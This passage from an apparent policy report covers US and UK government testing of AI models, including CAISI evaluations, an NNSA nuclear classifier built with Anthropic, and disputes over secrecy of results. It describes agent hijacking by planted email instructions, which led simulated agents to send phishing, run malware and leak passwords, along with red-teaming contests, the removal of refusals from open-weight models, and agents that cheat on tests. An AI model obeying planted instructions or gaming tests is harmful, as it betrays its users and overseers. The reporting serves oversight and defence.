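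CAISI points out that users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals altogether, so the safeguard results are a lower bound on how easily people can misuse such a model. A company can use these results to predict how a downloaded model will behave if nobody tampers with it. But a determined attacker would remove the refusals, so the capability scores matter more for assessing the risk from that attacker.

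### Agents that follow a stranger's instructions

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. To test this safely, CAISI built a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It published its first hijacking experiments in January 2025. In the September evaluation, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. Inside the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' passwords.

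A fixed list of known attacks soon becomes too easy a test. None of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, for example. CAISI therefore also measures how much effort it takes to break into a model, using an automated red-teaming system that generates attacks, keeps the more successful ones and varies them. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. That comparison is weaker evidence than the tests with public attacks, because it used only one malicious task and one way of delivering the instructions, while those tests covered four tasks and three ways of delivering them.

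People can find attacks that software misses. CAISI, UK AISI, several developers and the security company Gray Swan analyzed a public contest that Gray Swan had hosted. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes how more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but not the other way round.

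These results are useful mainly to companies that want to use agents, and CAISI presents security as a condition for deploying them in "economically valuable settings". A hijacked office assistant mostly harms its owner. More people would be at risk if the agent controlled equipment that many depend on, but the simulated office does not test that.

### A joint test with Britain

UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 23 July 2026. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and planned to make it downloadable by 27 July, so the evaluation gave defenders at most a few days' warning before attackers could run their own copies.

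The two institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent weaknesses in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and a practice network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 machines, and the full attack has 32 steps, which take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave each model initial access and a fixed limit on how much text it could process.

| Result, from CAISI (2026) | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
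|---|---|---|
| Exploits that gave full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps reached in the practice network, out of 32 | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks on the practice network, out of 10 | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best public models |

CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own when someone directs it to and gives it a way in. CAISI tested it on a practice network with no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built attack route, so a well-run hospital network should be harder to break into.

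The table is also evidence about American models. The testers switched off those models' usual filters to measure their full ability, and found them much more capable of attack than Kimi K3, the Chinese model under examination. A reader mainly interested in catastrophic risk would learn more from the American models' results than from Kimi K3's.

CAISI called the evaluation preliminary. It based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, so that score is more uncertain than those of other models. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the assessment of 8 July and 24% in the joint evaluation two weeks later, although CAISI had put the standard error of the earlier score at 0.9 points. Changes in the test set-up, which a standard error does not capture, may explain the difference.

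### DualChem

In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from the cooperative research and development agreement that it and CAISI announced in February 2025. Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules, planning syntheses and managing information. Experts selected them, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Earlier chemistry benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions are realistic and ambiguous. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gives the example of making a protein, where the same process can produce a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale keeps the questions private.

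Scale tested about 30 frontier models. On average they answered roughly 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. A model that scored 50% after answering each question once would have a standard error of about two points, so the gap is too large to be chance.

Scale also found that models' judgements of how serious a question's risks were differed significantly from the experts'. Models answered most of the questions they flagged as potentially dual-use. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer more often when the reverse was true, but found no such relationship.

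This second result is probably more useful for safety. Worryingly, recognising a risk seems to have had little effect on what the models did. Most people who ask about chemistry have good reasons, so answering a dual-use question is not a failure in itself. Developers could use the finding about risk recognition to improve refusals without blocking ordinary chemists.

The accuracy figure is harder to interpret. Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model, but a question set tests the model alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the Scale Labs study described earlier, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, but models alone often did better still. A model's own score can therefore overstate how well a beginner will do with it.

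DualChem also cannot test whether someone could obtain controlled ingredients, handle toxic materials or notice a wrong answer. A model that is wrong half the time might be too unreliable for a drug company but still worry a security official. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. To do so, officials would need a danger threshold, which NIST's guidelines do not provide.

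Scale builds testing systems for governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in this work, and Fenkell says the company could repeat the exercise in any area the government cares about. The exercise is still closer to risk testing in purpose than most of NIST's programmes, because the government chose the subject for security reasons and the questions concern a serious harm.

### Counting the published evaluations

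The table classifies seven public evaluations that CAISI conducted or contributed to between June 2025, when it got that name, and October 2026. "Main" marks the chief purpose and "part" a secondary one. Some of the classifications are debatable, especially for GLM-5.2, because much of that report concerns cyber attacks and safeguards.

| Evaluation | Catastrophic misuse | Security of users | Competition with China | Political content |
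|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1, September 2025 | Part | Part | Main | Part |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Part | – | Main | Part |
| Agent red-teaming contest, early 2026 | – | Main | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Part | – | Main | – |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Part | Part | Main | – |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Main | – | Part | – |
| DualChem, October 2026 | Main | – | – | – |
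| **Main purpose in** | **2** | **1** | **4** | **0** |
| **Any role in** | **6** | **3** | **5** | **2** |

Competition with China is the most common main purpose of the seven evaluations, but six provide some information about misuse. In the evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, this information comes only from a few cyber benchmarks, run alongside tests of mathematics, science and software. The other four tested safeguards, practical attacks or dual-use chemistry.

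Political content is a small part of this testing. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese and 7% in English. This helps buyers know whether a chatbot repeats propaganda, but it is unrelated to weapons.

The count excludes CAISI's study of agents that cheat on tests, which fits none of the four purposes. It also excludes the hijacking experiments of January 2025 and two joint tests with UK AISI from late 2024. In the joint tests, the institutes evaluated two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before their release and published the results. The later evaluations of Chinese models include American models only for comparison.

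### Did risk testing survive as national security?

American testing for frontier risks may have survived the change of government in 2025 only as national security work. There is good evidence that this work continued. The TRAINS taskforce kept its members, Anthropic and OpenAI kept their agreements, and three more developers joined them. The AI Action Plan ordered the government to "build, maintain, and update" security evaluations, while the guidance on misuse stalled and the consortium dropped the word "safety". A developer may also find it easier to give an unprotected model to a government body that can keep the results secret.

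"The one channel" is an overstatement, because work on agent hijacking also continued, and CAISI justifies that work largely as a way to help companies adopt agents. Much of the public evidence on cyber risk came out in reports about Chinese competition. NIST's 2027 budget request also mixes security and commercial reasons.

The public record also does not show how well testing of American models survived. More agreements give CAISI more access, but outsiders do not know how many models it tested under them or whether any developer changed or delayed a release because of the results. Some cyber testing will stay secret because Executive Order 14409 provides for classified benchmarks.

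The security framing suits harms that involve an enemy, such as a state using a model to attack a power grid or a group seeking a chemical or biological weapon. It also gives officials a reason to test American models for the same skills. It is poorly suited to accidents, systems that treat people unfairly, and persuasion that does not come from a foreign government.

For people who worry about catastrophe, the biggest omission is testing for whether an AI system would do serious harm without anyone directing it. CAISI's agent security tests begin with an attacker who plants instructions, and its cyber tests begin with an instruction to attack. They show what a model can do when someone wants to cause damage. None of the four lines of testing that NIST described in March 2026 is meant to measure a model's propensity to do the same on its own.

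## What do the national laboratories test about AI and nuclear knowledge?

CAISI's published evaluations cover cyber attacks, chemistry and biology. The public work on nuclear weapons comes mainly from the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The NNSA oversees Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that design and maintain America's warheads. Counting only NIST's funding therefore leaves out the American testing most clearly aimed at catastrophic capabilities.

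### Why developers need the state

A benchmark needs questions with correct answers, and the most important answers about nuclear weapons are secret by law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about designing and making the weapons until the government declassifies it, even if a private citizen worked it out. A company therefore cannot write the most important questions, and its staff could not tell a correct answer from a wrong one. If a model answered correctly, the transcript itself could be secret, so the computers used for testing need protection as well as the questions.

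OpenAI had nine specialists in nuclear and radiological subjects question a version of its o1 model that it had not trained to refuse. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT, wrote the questions for two knowledge tests, and OpenAI reports that o1 scored 70% on one of them. The company used no classified information, and it acknowledged that this limited what its results could show and that a full evaluation would need the Energy Department's help.

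Private testers can more easily work on questions that have no secret answers. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents a benchmark, built with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that tests how models respond to nuclear policy scenarios. The results are relevant to officials who might consult a model in a crisis, but they don't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

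### Red-teaming Claude

In April 2024 NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Experts tested whether people could use it to help develop weapons. Under a pilot programme that ran until February 2025, they could also test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic prepared the models for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

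Anthropic did not disclose the findings because of their sensitivity, so outsiders do not know whether Claude revealed anything dangerous. The company told Axios that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

In a national security memorandum of October 2024, President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings. He asked for facilities that could run tests with restricted data, automated evaluations that the testers would update regularly, and secure ways to transfer developers' models to the government. The Energy Department is also a member of CAISI's TRAINS taskforce.

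### From red-teaming to a classifier

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier, which is software that sorts text into categories. It is meant to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. This was difficult because NNSA could not share its secrets with Anthropic, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

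Anthropic describes how it and NNSA worked within the limits of classification. NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of warning signs, classified at a level that let it share the list with the company. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier. They then used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial test prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA. The agency checked the labels and could correct mistakes without revealing its secret reasons. Anthropic made changes in response and repeated the process.

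Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). In preliminary testing it caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The classifier raised no false alarms, so all its errors were harmful prompts that it missed. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and those misses made up 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. If there were about 300, only about 80 were harmless.

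Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless prompts would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 80. Anthropic also does not say whether the final figures come from new prompts or from ones it had used to improve the classifier. Reusing prompts would make the figures optimistic.

### A million conversations

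A classifier's usefulness depends heavily on how rare the harmful conversations are. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. (These numbers are made up, and Anthropic has not published a false-alarm rate for real traffic.)

true alerts = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alerts = 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alert in 106 is real. The classifier labels 99.9% of the conversations correctly, but so would software that never flagged anything, which would be right 99.999% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide when harm is this rare. The false-alarm rate matters much more:

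| False-alarm rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

A company that closed every flagged account would punish about a hundred innocent users for each guilty one, so an alert can only be a reason to look more closely. Reviewing the 1,010 or so alerts at five minutes each would take about 84 hours, which a large company can easily spare for a danger this serious. However, staff would intrude on users' privacy by reading about a thousand harmless conversations.

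A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it clears 99% of them and keeps 95% of the harmful conversations. About 10 false alerts and 9 true ones would remain, and a specialist could study each one. This assumes that the second check does not make the same mistakes as the classifier. Anthropic found that its classifier wrongly flagged conversations about nuclear weapons when events in the Middle East were in the news. Its second stage, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

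Looking at whole accounts would also help, because someone who seriously wants a weapon is likely to have many suspicious conversations. If false alarms were random, they would rarely hit the same person three times, but a nuclear engineering student might set off the classifier every week.

The example may be too pessimistic, because most chatbot conversations aren't about nuclear subjects and a classifier should almost never flag a request for a recipe. If only 1,000 of the million conversations were harmless ones about nuclear subjects, and the classifier wrongly flagged 3.6% of them and no other harmless conversations, there would be 36 false alerts and about a fifth of all alerts would be real. A developer would need to test the classifier on a large sample of ordinary traffic to show that false alerts are this rare.

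Anthropic deployed the classifier as an experiment on a percentage of Claude's traffic and says it has worked well there. For example, it caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. That was a fair blind test, but the red teamers were writing deliberately worrying prompts, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would catch a careful spy trying to sound like a student.

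### Other developers

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool.

The laboratories' other well-documented agreements with developers are mostly about using AI. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to give about 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories access to its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. For work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review proposed uses and advise on AI safety. By August 2025 OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer on a classified network, which NNSA (2025) announced as a way to speed up research.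 Testing a model with secret questions requires running it on a secret network, so these arrangements could make later tests easier.

They also make the laboratories customers of the companies. Anthropic (2025) said that Livermore was extending Claude to about 10,000 staff. A laboratory that relies on a model has a practical reason to find its faults, but might hesitate to publicise a fault if it could lose access to the model as a result. There is no evidence that this has affected NNSA's tests, but the results are secret, so any such evidence would be unlikely to become public.

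Some of the laboratories' testing is meant to protect AI systems from attackers rather than the public from AI. In April 2026 the Energy Department and Livermore launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed. Utilities, grid operators and their suppliers can upload a model, attack it and compare its resistance with that of other models, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Like CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, the comparisons could guide purchases, but these buyers run power grids, where a hijacked model could harm many people.

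### Does the arrangement work?

NNSA's expertise is a strong argument for its work. Its staff know which information is dangerous, which no private tester can fully know, and they turned some of that knowledge into a list that an outside company could use. Its testing led to a working safeguard on a commercial product, which the public record does not show for most of CAISI's evaluations.

One objection is that the danger was already small. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, calls Anthropic's promise security theatre. She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. Some evidence from the laboratories supports her premise. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia says commercial models often fall short on NNSA's questions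 because they lack the laboratories' specialised data. The three weapons laboratories have built a prototype model trained on data from all of them.

Khlaaf's argument proves less than she suggests. A model that cannot satisfy a weapons scientist might still save a beginner time by explaining and combining public material. The classifier can also detect someone seeking help with a weapon, even if Claude's answers would be useless to them. NNSA's red teamers were in a position to test her premise, but the public cannot see what they found. Anthropic's decision to build a classifier afterwards is weak evidence either way, because a cautious company might do so even after reassuring results.

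The secrecy is hard to avoid, since a list of the questions a model answered correctly would help the wrong people. But NNSA could publish the number of models tested, or an overall judgement of the danger, without giving away weapons information. (CAISI's confidential results raise a wider dispute over secrecy, which the next section covers.)

Coverage is also narrow. The published details concern only Anthropic's models, and a classifier on Anthropic's servers cannot monitor a model that people download and run themselves. CAISI's agreements with other developers allow security testing of their models, but do not show that anyone tests those models on nuclear secrets.

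Participation also depends on both sides' goodwill. According to KIOS's *OpenAI announces Pentagon deal after Trump bans Anthropic* (2026), President Trump ordered every federal agency in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026). The disagreement about military contracts had put the main public example of nuclear safety testing in doubt.

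The order did not immediately end secret work with Anthropic. In June, during the phase-out, an official said the company and US intelligence agencies had used its Mythos model to find weaknesses in classified government systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). An executive order that month set up a voluntary framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to a month before release.

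### Could the same model work for biology?

Most biological knowledge is in journals and textbooks, so private testers can write good questions and check the answers, as SecureBio did for its virology test. Developers also run demanding tests themselves. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes virology tasks, red-teaming by experts and trials of how much the model helps people acquire biological weapons. Without needing classified information, the company decided to release the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require them.

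The laboratories also work on AI and biology. For example, one Los Alamos division has studied how scientists could safely use models like GPT-4o in bioscience, according to Engadget. But the government's special advantage is smaller in biology than in nuclear physics. It probably lies in classified information about who is seeking biological weapons and where they get stuck, and in laboratories that can legally handle dangerous organisms. NNSA's method of turning secrets into a list that a company can use would suit that classified information.

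A biology classifier would be harder to use. Suppose 50,000 of the million conversations are harmless and about biology or medicine, and the classifier wrongly flags 3.6% of them, as in the nuclear example. That would produce 1,800 false alerts instead of 36. Many would also be harder to judge, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask for the same procedure. Government experts could help reviewers with difficult cases, but they would have to make many more judgements about intent, and a secret answer key wouldn't help much with those.

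## Who controls US test results, and why did publication stop?

CAISI can test a model, but in 2026 White House officials increasingly decided what happened to the results. In June they told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order. The administration has not given a public reason. Press reports point to worry about models that can carry out cyber-attacks and to a struggle over who should evaluate them.

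### From April to June

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and lasted four days. The White House demanded his resignation after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

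On 5 May CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said then that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. White House officials made CAISI take the announcement down while they finished the executive order. The agreements seem to have survived, because CAISI kept testing.

Trump called off signing a first version of the executive order because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days and adds the commerce secretary to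 the officials the lead agencies must consult.

The instruction to stop publishing came within days. The main account is a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Some officials saw this as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more say over evaluation, and some were upset that the order directed a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the halt, and said the administration was "working closely together".

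### How Executive Order 14409 works

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber skills and a voluntary framework for developers to submit models for that test.

A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". Agencies assess the model's hacking ability with the classified benchmark. The NSA director decides what score makes a model "covered" and whether a particular model has reached it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. The government may then have up to 30 days of access to a covered model before the developer releases it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners,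 who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer than the partners.

The order rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models, so a developer can decline to take part. It doesn't mention CAISI, and the commerce secretary is consulted through NIST's director. However, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the centre was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards.

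Unlike NIST's guidelines, the order gives the government a danger threshold. But it covers only cyber capability, so a model that excelled at virology but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it. The threshold is also secret, and the same person sets and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside it has the expertise and access to catch mistakes.

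The director has room for judgement when a score falls near the threshold. Suppose the benchmark had 40 hacking tasks and the threshold was half of them. A model that solved 17 would score 42.5%, with a 95% interval from about 27% to 58%. The director could reasonably clear the model because its score is below half, or designate it because the interval includes half. Outsiders who know neither the score nor the rule cannot check whether the director treats developers consistently.

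The White House had finished the framework by the beginning of August, roughly on time, but had not published it by 10 September. CBS News found that neither the administration nor the companies have to release review results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework.

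### What exactly stopped

The June instruction applied to CAISI's public assessments of models. The centre kept testing and working with other agencies. Two of its assessments, both on Chinese models, still came out in July. NIST's other work continued.

| Work | What happened after the June instruction |
|---|---|
| Testing models for the government | Continued out of public view |
| CAISI's assessments of Chinese models | GLM-5.2 on 8 July and Kimi K3, with UK AISI, on 23 July; apparently none since |
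| CAISI's assessments of unreleased American models | None, as before; the last were in late 2024 |
| NIST's performance testing | NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation in July |
| Guidance | Incident practices in October; a draft on measuring uplift in November |
| Work with private partners | Scale AI published DualChem in October |

None of the reporting explains the two July assessments. Officials may have exempted Chinese models, since the administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate them, or they may have lifted the instruction for a time. The second explanation fits less well with the lack of published assessments afterwards. By November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is true of its model assessments but not of its guidance.

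The public also lost less information through the halt than it first appears. CAISI had published only a handful of its evaluations by early May, and most of what it knew about unreleased American models was already confidential. In June the public lost a regular source of information about Chinese competitors and any prospect that the centre would start to report on American models in the same way.

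### Who does CAISI answer to?

The centre is formally part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, but the White House has intervened directly in its leadership, website and publications. The White House has also made some of the largest decisions about AI without giving the centre much of a role.

*Third AI leader out in a year*, from Straight Arrow News, reports that in June the Commerce Department barred foreign users from Anthropic's strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall held technical meetings with the company. But Transformer attributes the outcome mainly to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks, saying Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.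 Without published test results, outsiders cannot judge whether the evidence justified imposing or lifting the restrictions.

In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software weaknesses. Commerce took part but CAISI did not, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, and the administration did not explain it. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head of CAISI and still held both jobs in November.

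In August Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include the Pentagon's technology chief and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). The force began work that month with a 120-day deadline and told AI laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

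The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two unnamed former government officials. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. CNA had reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. An informal arrangement is harder to oversee than a formal transfer, because Congress and the public have no document showing who may give instructions or change a report.

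Cairncross lost his job later in November. He had implemented the June order, but *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives his lack of credentials as the reason he was replaced. There is no sign yet that his successor, Kirsten Davies, will let CAISI resume its reports.

### The case for keeping results secret

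The administration has not made its argument publicly. The closest it has come is a clause in the order that makes the government's access to models subject to confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure terms.

One argument for withholding results is that they can help attackers. A report that a certain trick defeats a model's refusals, or that one model is far better than the rest at breaking into company networks, would show criminals where to start. Another argument is that developers share more when they expect discretion. They give CAISI unreleased models and versions with the safeguards removed, which they have no legal duty to provide. A company that expected an embarrassing report just before a launch might stop sharing them.

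Both arguments are good reasons to hide attack methods, test questions and results on unreleased models, but weaker reasons to hide a summary of how a model performed once it is on sale. CAISI and UK AISI published Kimi K3's cyber results days before anyone could download the model, so officials evidently thought warning defenders was worth some risk. The argument about cooperation does not apply to Kimi K3, because CAISI does not depend on Chinese developers for access. But American developers also accept some publicity. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Transformer takes this as a sign that UK AISI is better at the work, though CAISI may have found weaknesses that nobody disclosed.

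### The case against

Secrecy makes errors harder to find. GLM-5.2's score on the same hacking benchmark changed between two CAISI reports, and readers could notice this only because both results were public. An error in the NSA's classified benchmark could affect every model tested with it, and the developers could not compare their results with anyone else's.

Some critics also told the Associated Press they fear that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He wants officials to explain such consequential decisions publicly.

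None of the reporting shows that anyone has altered a CAISI finding, and some people think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. But the White House has shown that it can stop a report, which is easier than editing one and can hide the same facts. Because of the secrecy, few people could tell if officials did change a finding.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

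The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These non-profit bodies work under long-term government contracts that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. They also have cleared staff and secure facilities. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which the order does not specify.

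This would separate the people who check the benchmark from the person who sets the threshold, though it would add some delay. It would provide less independence from the government, because the assessors depend on the Defense Department for contracts and the NSA is part of that department. The public would learn who qualifies as a trusted partner, but not how the models performed.

The accord relies on private auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. Auditors may find problems that CAISI never sees, but the companies choose and pay them, and the published milestones do not require anyone to release the findings.

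Several proposals in Congress would give CAISI a basis in law. One, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026), would require the centre to follow federal policies on scientific integrity and let staff and outsiders report breaches confidentially, which could help an employee who saw an official distort a result. The bill would also bar agencies from using information that companies share with the centre to regulate those companies, which should encourage cooperation. But it would authorise only $10 million for 2027, expire after six years and create no duty to publish test results. The centre would report to Congress each year on its budget, goals and measures of success. NIST's director or a designee would lead it, and since the president appoints NIST's director, the White House would keep its influence over the centre.

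The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved in June, would also order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce's duty to promote growth could conflict with safety. Energy has the strongest technical case because of its laboratories, but judging by its nuclear tests of Claude, results would probably remain secret there too.

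The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST but keep it within Commerce. CAISI would license private organisations to audit frontier models. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. According to Transformer, the draft has almost no chance of passing in this Congress because it would override state AI laws.

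A statute would make it harder for an administration to close CAISI, and the added security might help it recruit, but neither would have prevented the June halt. Congress could address the halt more directly by requiring CAISI to publish a short summary for each model within a fixed time after the model's release. The summary would leave out attack methods and test questions, and CAISI would have to explain any delay to Congress in writing. Developers might respond by sharing less, so the requirement would work best if Congress also made them provide access.

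## What does the UK AI Security Institute spend its money on?

UK AISI had a budget of £66 million in the financial year ending March 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the institute until the summer of 2026, planned to give it £60 million in each of the following four years to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025). That was a 9% cut in the first year, and inflation would have reduced the budget's value further. DSIT warned that its figures were only a guide, because it could move money between years and programmes.

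The government changed course in October 2026, when the chancellor, John Healey, gave the institute another £120 million to test new AI systems and develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement does not specify a period for this sum, although it gives the AI Economics Institute its extra money "over the next three years". If UK AISI spends the £120 million evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it will have about £100 million a year in total.

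According to *Budget Bytes* (2026), techUK, the technology companies' trade body, had asked for more AISI funding in its submission to the Treasury before the increase, partly because the institute gives Britain influence abroad.

### Eight times the American budget?

AP's estimate that CAISI gets about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget is right for the current year at an exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound, which makes £60 million about $81 million. That rate comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September, compares CAISI's $10 million with the previous year's £66 million, which makes the American share about one-ninth.

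The gap changes a good deal with what each side includes.

| Comparison | United States | United Kingdom | UK as a multiple of US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's 2026 appropriation and the UK plan for 2026/27 | $10M | $81M | 8 |
| The same, with half of CAISI's loan | $15M | $81M | 5.4 |
| CAISI's 2027 request and the UK plan for 2027/28 | $27M | $81M | 3 |
| The same, with the extra £120M spread over three years | $27M | $134M | 5 |
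| NIST's whole AI line for 2026 and the UK plan for 2026/27 | $56M | $81M | 1.4 |

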